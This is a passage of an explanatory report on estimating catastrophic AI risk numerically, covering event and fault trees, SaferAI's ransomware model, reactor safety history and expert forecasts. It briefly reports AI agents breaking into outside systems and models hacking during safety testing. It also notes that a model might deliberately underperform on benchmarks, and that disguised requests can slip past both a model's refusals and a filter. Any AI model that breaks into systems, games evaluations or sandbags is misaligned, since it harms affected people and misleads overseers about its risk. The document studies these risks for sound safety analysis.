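The incident also showed that safeguards meant to stop attackers can hinder defenders. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American frontier models but ran into their guardrails, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, instead, Axios reported. This effect is easy to miss when listing barriers, and a risk model that counted the guardrails only as protection would have underestimated the risk.

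The incident provides much less evidence about the later steps. Nobody knows how likely a similar breach would be to reach a power grid, or to go unnoticed long enough to kill people, so one analyst's judgement about one event could determine whether the industry met its limit. Suppose an analyst gives the Hugging Face breach a 1 in 1,000 chance of having ended in catastrophe, and each of the other three episodes 1 in 100,000. The total for the year is 0.00103, about ten times a tolerance of 1 in 10,000. If the figure for Hugging Face were 1 in 50,000, the total would be half the tolerance.

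The number of precursors counted also depends on who looks for them. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, but developers have little reason to search for events that count against them. In early August, AISI and another testing organisation disclosed further cases from July, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

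A cap on reported events would penalise the companies that monitor their models most carefully, unless a regulator required the same monitoring from everyone. AISI discovered its own incident only because general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and it then began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. Any cases it finds will raise the recorded rate for the months when they occurred, without any change in how the models behaved.

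## Estimating the probability with a causal model

No break-in by an AI agent has ended in mass death, so analysts can't estimate the probability by counting cases. They can instead split the path from the break-in to the deaths into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. Engineers have long used this method for accidents too rare to count.

### Multiplying through a chain of events

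An **event tree** starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. In the invented example below, AI agents break into outside systems about four times a year, and three more things have to happen before more than 50 people die. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins per year | 4 | 1.3–12 |
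| The agent reaches a system that lives depend on | 1% | 0.1–10% |
| The operators fail to stop it in time | 10% | 3–30% |
| The failure kills more than 50 people | 5% | 1–25% |
| **Catastrophes per year** | **1 in 5,000** | **1 in 125,000 to 1 in 200** |

The best estimate is 4 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.0002 per year. The range in the last row assumes that the errors in the four estimates are independent, so an overestimate at one step often offsets an underestimate at another. If all four estimates erred in the same direction, the range would run from about 1 in 2.6 million to 1 in 11.

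If each estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low, the average over the narrower range is about 1 in 750. That is nearly seven times the best estimate, because the high values raise the average much more than the low ones reduce it. A regulator with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 could not tell from this table whether the risk exceeds it, because the best estimate is twice the tolerance but the bottom of the range is far below it.

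A **fault tree** works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose the operators fail if their alarm doesn't sound (4%) or if the staff respond too late (6%). The chance of at least one of these is 1 − 0.96 × 0.94, which gives the 10% in the table. Adding a second alarm that fails independently of the first would cut the chance of a silent intrusion from 4% to 0.16%. But if there were also a 1% chance that an intruder could switch off both alarms with one command, the figure would rise to about 1.2%, seven times as high.

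Analysts represent such shared causes with a **Bayesian network**, a diagram of events and the conditions they depend on. In the diagram, one condition, such as the attacker's skill, can affect several steps.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that risk modeling has to combine scenarios with probabilities. Probabilities alone leave out parts of the risk, but people need them to weigh a risk against its benefits. They find that most work on AI has only one of the two.

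### SaferAI's method in one scenario

In December 2025, the research group SaferAI published a general method for modeling AI risks and an application of it to cyberattacks. The first of the method's six steps is to choose scenarios. Murray and colleagues combine types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 combinations for cybersecurity. They keep the ones that are realistic and either common in the past or likely to change with AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) kept nine in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from an amateur's invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state.

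One of the nine scenarios involves gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. It is the only one for which human experts estimated the effect of AI, so it is the best one to follow.

The second step divides the scenario into four factors: the number of gangs, the attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. The researchers split the chance of success further, using a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assume that an attack succeeds only if every tactic works. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but each split can leave out a route that an expert would have considered if asked about the attack as a whole.

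In the third step, the researchers estimate the risk without AI:

10 gangs × 200 attacks per year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = $102 million per year

The figure of ten gangs is itself the product of several estimates. The researchers start with about 700 groups that carry out ransomware attacks and assume that 200 are the right size. They estimate that 40% of those target companies in this range, that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of what is left get in through a software flaw. Lower fractions reduce the result to one gang, and higher ones raise it to 40. With the other factors fixed, that range alone would put the annual damage between $10 million and $410 million.

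They also checked the total against an outside figure. If everyone who carries out ransomware attacks earned as much as the members of these gangs, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year. The analytics firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but twice as many gangs each making half as many attacks would fit equally well. The comparison also does little to test the damage estimate, because about 80% of the modeled cost of an attack is recovery rather than ransom.

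A cybersecurity expert reviewed each set of estimates. To test whether these reviews catch mistakes, the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. Other risk modellers should copy this test, but three catches by one person are weak evidence. A reviewer who noticed only 37% of such errors would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. The test also can't detect a mistake that the reviewer shares with the researchers.

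### From benchmark scores to changed probabilities

The fourth step is to choose measurements of AI ability relevant to each factor. The researchers considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and used two. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for the AI to find, exploit or repair. Neither fits every factor. For example, they used Cybench for ransom negotiations mainly because some of its exercises involve encryption.

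In the fifth step, experts translate scores into probabilities. The researchers ask them to suppose that a given task is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve, and then to estimate how likely a gang with full access to that model is to complete one stage of the attack. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts then discuss one another's answers and revise their own.

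This is hard work for the experts, who each had to give 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of ability. Only nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part. One of the nine estimated a factor with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently having overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

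The last step combines the experts' estimates by simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the ranges that expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results form a distribution of annual damage instead of a single number.

Once the mapping exists, anyone can estimate the damage a new AI model would cause by running the benchmarks on it. But if the model solves every task, the method can't distinguish it from a more capable successor.

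### What the cyber results can support

Estimated damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose the most for amateur invoice fraud. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, so a test that measured only whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would miss part of the effect.

Estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated specialists thought that AI tools of the time would get in the way of skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that the specialists gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the original estimates, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. Suppose the best guess is ten gangs. With the researchers' formula, a range of 1 to 40 gives an average of 13.5, while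 a range of 5 to 15 gives 10. At least part of the apparent drop in damage could therefore come from how the specialists set their ranges.

In the ransomware scenario, the results depended heavily on who made the estimates. The simulated specialists' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human experts therefore estimated a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, their results are too low.

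Other simplifications raise or lower the totals. The researchers assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond with AI of their own, both of which raise the estimates. They also favour kinds of attack that already happen and treat the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

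A more basic problem for studying catastrophe is that the method estimates average damage. The ransomware figure of $102 million comes from about 128 successful attacks a year at $0.8 million each. One $10 billion attack per century would cause nearly the same average annual damage, but unlike the smaller attacks, it would count as a catastrophe under California's law. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average and will probably understate the risk if a few extreme events cause much of the harm. They recommend modelling those events separately.

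### Loss of control and causes nobody listed

The researchers have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, but they also intend it for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. They note that loss of control has no ordinary baseline. Experts can adjust a starting figure for ransomware gangs, but they have to guess the number of AI escapes from scratch.

Loss of control also makes the benchmark scores less trustworthy. Murray and colleagues note that an AI model might deliberately do badly on tests, which would lower every estimate at once. They expect the probability of this to matter more than any other number in the causal model.

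The estimate should also include routes to catastrophe that nobody thought of, because, as Jackson and colleagues argue, a general-purpose AI model has no bounded list of failures. The standard way to include them in a Bayesian network is a "leak" probability, which covers all the causes left out of the diagram. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. That does little harm when comparing common kinds of ransomware attack, but it would be a serious omission for a catastrophe. If the listed routes add up to 1 in 1,000,000 per year and the leak is 1 in 10,000, the leak accounts for 99% of the risk.

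Analysts can also use coarser numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), who adapted the nuclear industry's probabilistic risk assessment to AI, start with an AI model's abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and trace how these might lead to harm. Instead of exact probabilities they use bands that each cover an order of magnitude or more. Murray and colleagues give their formula:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

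Bands better reflect how little the analyst knows, but multiplying them quickly widens the result. If each of the three probabilities lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the product could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000. The formula also assumes that somebody misuses the AI, so it would need changes to cover an AI model that causes harm without human intent.

Touzet and colleagues accept that precise numbers are not always feasible or appropriate. Britain's National Risk Register, for example, sorts pandemics, cyberattacks and other threats into categories of likelihood and impact. These categories are precise enough for deciding which threats deserve attention first, but not for checking whether a risk is within a limit of one in a million.

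### Fifty years of reactor estimates

Nuclear power provides the best test of such estimates. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used event trees and fault trees to estimate that the core of an American reactor would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979, two months before the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

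One accident did not prove Rasmussen's number wrong. American power reactors have now run for between 4,000 and 5,000 reactor-years, and at one melt per 20,000 reactor-years there would be about a one in five chance of at least one by now. The study's list of ways a reactor could fail turned out to be more useful than its estimate of the overall probability. It had drawn attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes at a time when regulators worried mostly about large pipe breaks. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and reduced the cooling water.

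The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at Rasmussen's rate, we would expect about one core melt. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores (smaller fuel melts would add to the count). If all five were independent, the chance of five or more at that rate would be about 0.4%. But one tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. If we count accidents instead of cores, the chance of three or more is 8%.

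This is a rough test, because Rasmussen's team studied two American designs and Chernobyl's reactor was very different. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years are compatible with a true rate between one per 32,000 reactor-years and one per 2,300. The record therefore supports Lewis's complaint about uncertainty more clearly than it refutes the estimate. Gathering this evidence took half a century and several hundred reactors. The reactors of 2026 work on the same physics as those of 1975, whereas AI developers replace their models within months.

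### Why testing can't confirm very small numbers

Testing can't easily confirm a very low probability estimated by a risk model. Two 1993 papers explained why this is true of software, which aircraft makers were then beginning to depend on for flight control.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that a clean record is weak evidence of future reliability. An assessor who starts with no strong opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Evidence about how carefully the programmers worked can justify more confidence, but not enough to support a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

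Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered getting around the problem by combining several less reliable parts. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million. Butler and Finelli objected that engineers can't assume independence, and that testing it takes as long as testing the whole system. Ruling out a joint failure rate above one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a joint failure.

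The same objection applies to safeguards on AI. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and adds a separate filter to catch any that get through. If each misses 1 in 1,000 disguised requests, and their failures are independent, then 1 in 1,000,000 gets past both. But a disguise that fools the model may well fool the filter too. If the filter misses 1 in 10 of the requests that fooled the model, then 1 in 10,000 gets past both, a hundred times as many.

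An event tree for AI has to include measured rates of safeguards failing together wherever possible. Testers can measure a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but not the one-in-a-billion figures that come from multiplying the failure rates of many supposedly independent safeguards. Requests disguised the way real attackers disguise them make better test material than random requests.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

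A calculation can also be wrong as a whole. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010, with particle colliders in mind, that a very small probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of disaster is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a developer claims a risk of one in a billion. An outside reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The result is:

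10^-9 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

The reviewer should therefore put the risk at about one in a million, a thousand times the developer's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from a possible flaw, so lowering the developer's figure to one in a trillion would barely change the reviewer's estimate.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is optimistic even for physics. The designers of the American Castle Bravo bomb, tested in 1954, assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react. It did, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they expected. Risk models for AI have had far less checking. If the chance of a serious flaw is 1 in 10, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1 in 100, the risk is about 1 in 1,000, however low the developer's estimate is.

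A second argument that relies on different assumptions can help a lot. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. In the developer's example, that would bring the risk back down to about 2 in a billion.

The probability of disaster if the argument is flawed is hard to estimate. Without the argument, the reviewer has to rely on a general opinion about how dangerous the technology is, and for AI those opinions vary enormously. The calculation can't supply the missing estimate, but it is still useful as a limit on what a developer can credibly claim.

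### What forecasters think

Many people fill that gap with expert opinion. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record on shorter-term questions, gave about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%.

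Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the extinction forecasts come to about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 per year. They differ by a factor of eight, but both are far above every limit on extinction risk derived from nuclear rules, asteroids or Kent's calculations, the loosest of which was 1 in 870,000. A government that trusted either group would therefore conclude that the risk from AI as a whole exceeds these limits. The forecasts would tell it very little about any one AI model, because they cover everything that anyone might build this century.

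Both groups' estimates deserve only limited trust, because nobody has a track record on questions that run to 2100. On a shorter question from the same tournament, the median expert expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad around 2030, and the median superforecaster around 2035. AI models did it in July 2025. Estimates also depend on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question described it.

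Narrower questions are more useful for a risk model. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and fell to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted safeguards, including screening synthetic DNA orders. The experts thus linked a test result to a change in risk, much as SaferAI's experts did for ransomware.

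Researchers can also compare a fivefold increase with experimental results. In the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI made novices an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with wide uncertainty. If an attacker had to complete three such tasks, AI would make success at all three about 2.9 times as likely (1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42). The remaining increase could come from more people trying, better AI or overestimation, and researchers can investigate each of these.

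### Discipline or false precision

Supporters of rough numerical estimates say that giving a number makes people accountable for what they believe. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts ten times as much cyber damage with AI. If the damage doesn't rise, somebody has to find out which estimate was wrong, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage can be consistent with almost any outcome. Murray and colleagues also propose publishing predictions of how much AI will help people in controlled trials before the trials take place, which would test individual steps in a risk model without waiting for harm.

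Statistics on real attacks are a weaker test because AI models and attackers' habits are changing at the same time. A rise in ransomware might come from a new AI model, from an older one that criminals have learned to use, or from something else.

Critics worry that a number makes guesswork look more reliable than it is, and the invented break-in example shows how easily that could happen. Halving each of the four best estimates leaves them all well within their ranges but lowers the annual risk from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 80,000. If the tolerance is 1 in 10,000, a clear failure becomes a clear pass. A developer that wanted to release its model could make this change without stating anything that an outsider could call false.

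That is a strong argument against publishing only the final number. It is a weaker argument against the method, because critics who can see all four estimates can challenge each one, whereas a bare statement that the risk is "low" gives them nothing specific to dispute. The range also matters, because both the original range and the halved one include the tolerance, so neither result should count as a pass.

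Rough estimates are more reliable for comparing safeguards than for judging the total risk. In the example, if better monitoring halves the chance that operators fail to stop an intruder, it halves the risk, whether the true figure is 1 in 125,000 or 1 in 200. A developer can therefore use a poor model to choose between two safeguards, even if they can't use it to determine whether either is enough.

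Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine estimated probabilities with fixed requirements that a system must meet in specified situations. They recommend the same combination for AI, but point out that developers can't yet give firm guarantees about systems whose inner workings they don't understand. They want more research into AI that engineers can prove is safe, particularly for the most severe risks, where an estimated probability is hardest to check.
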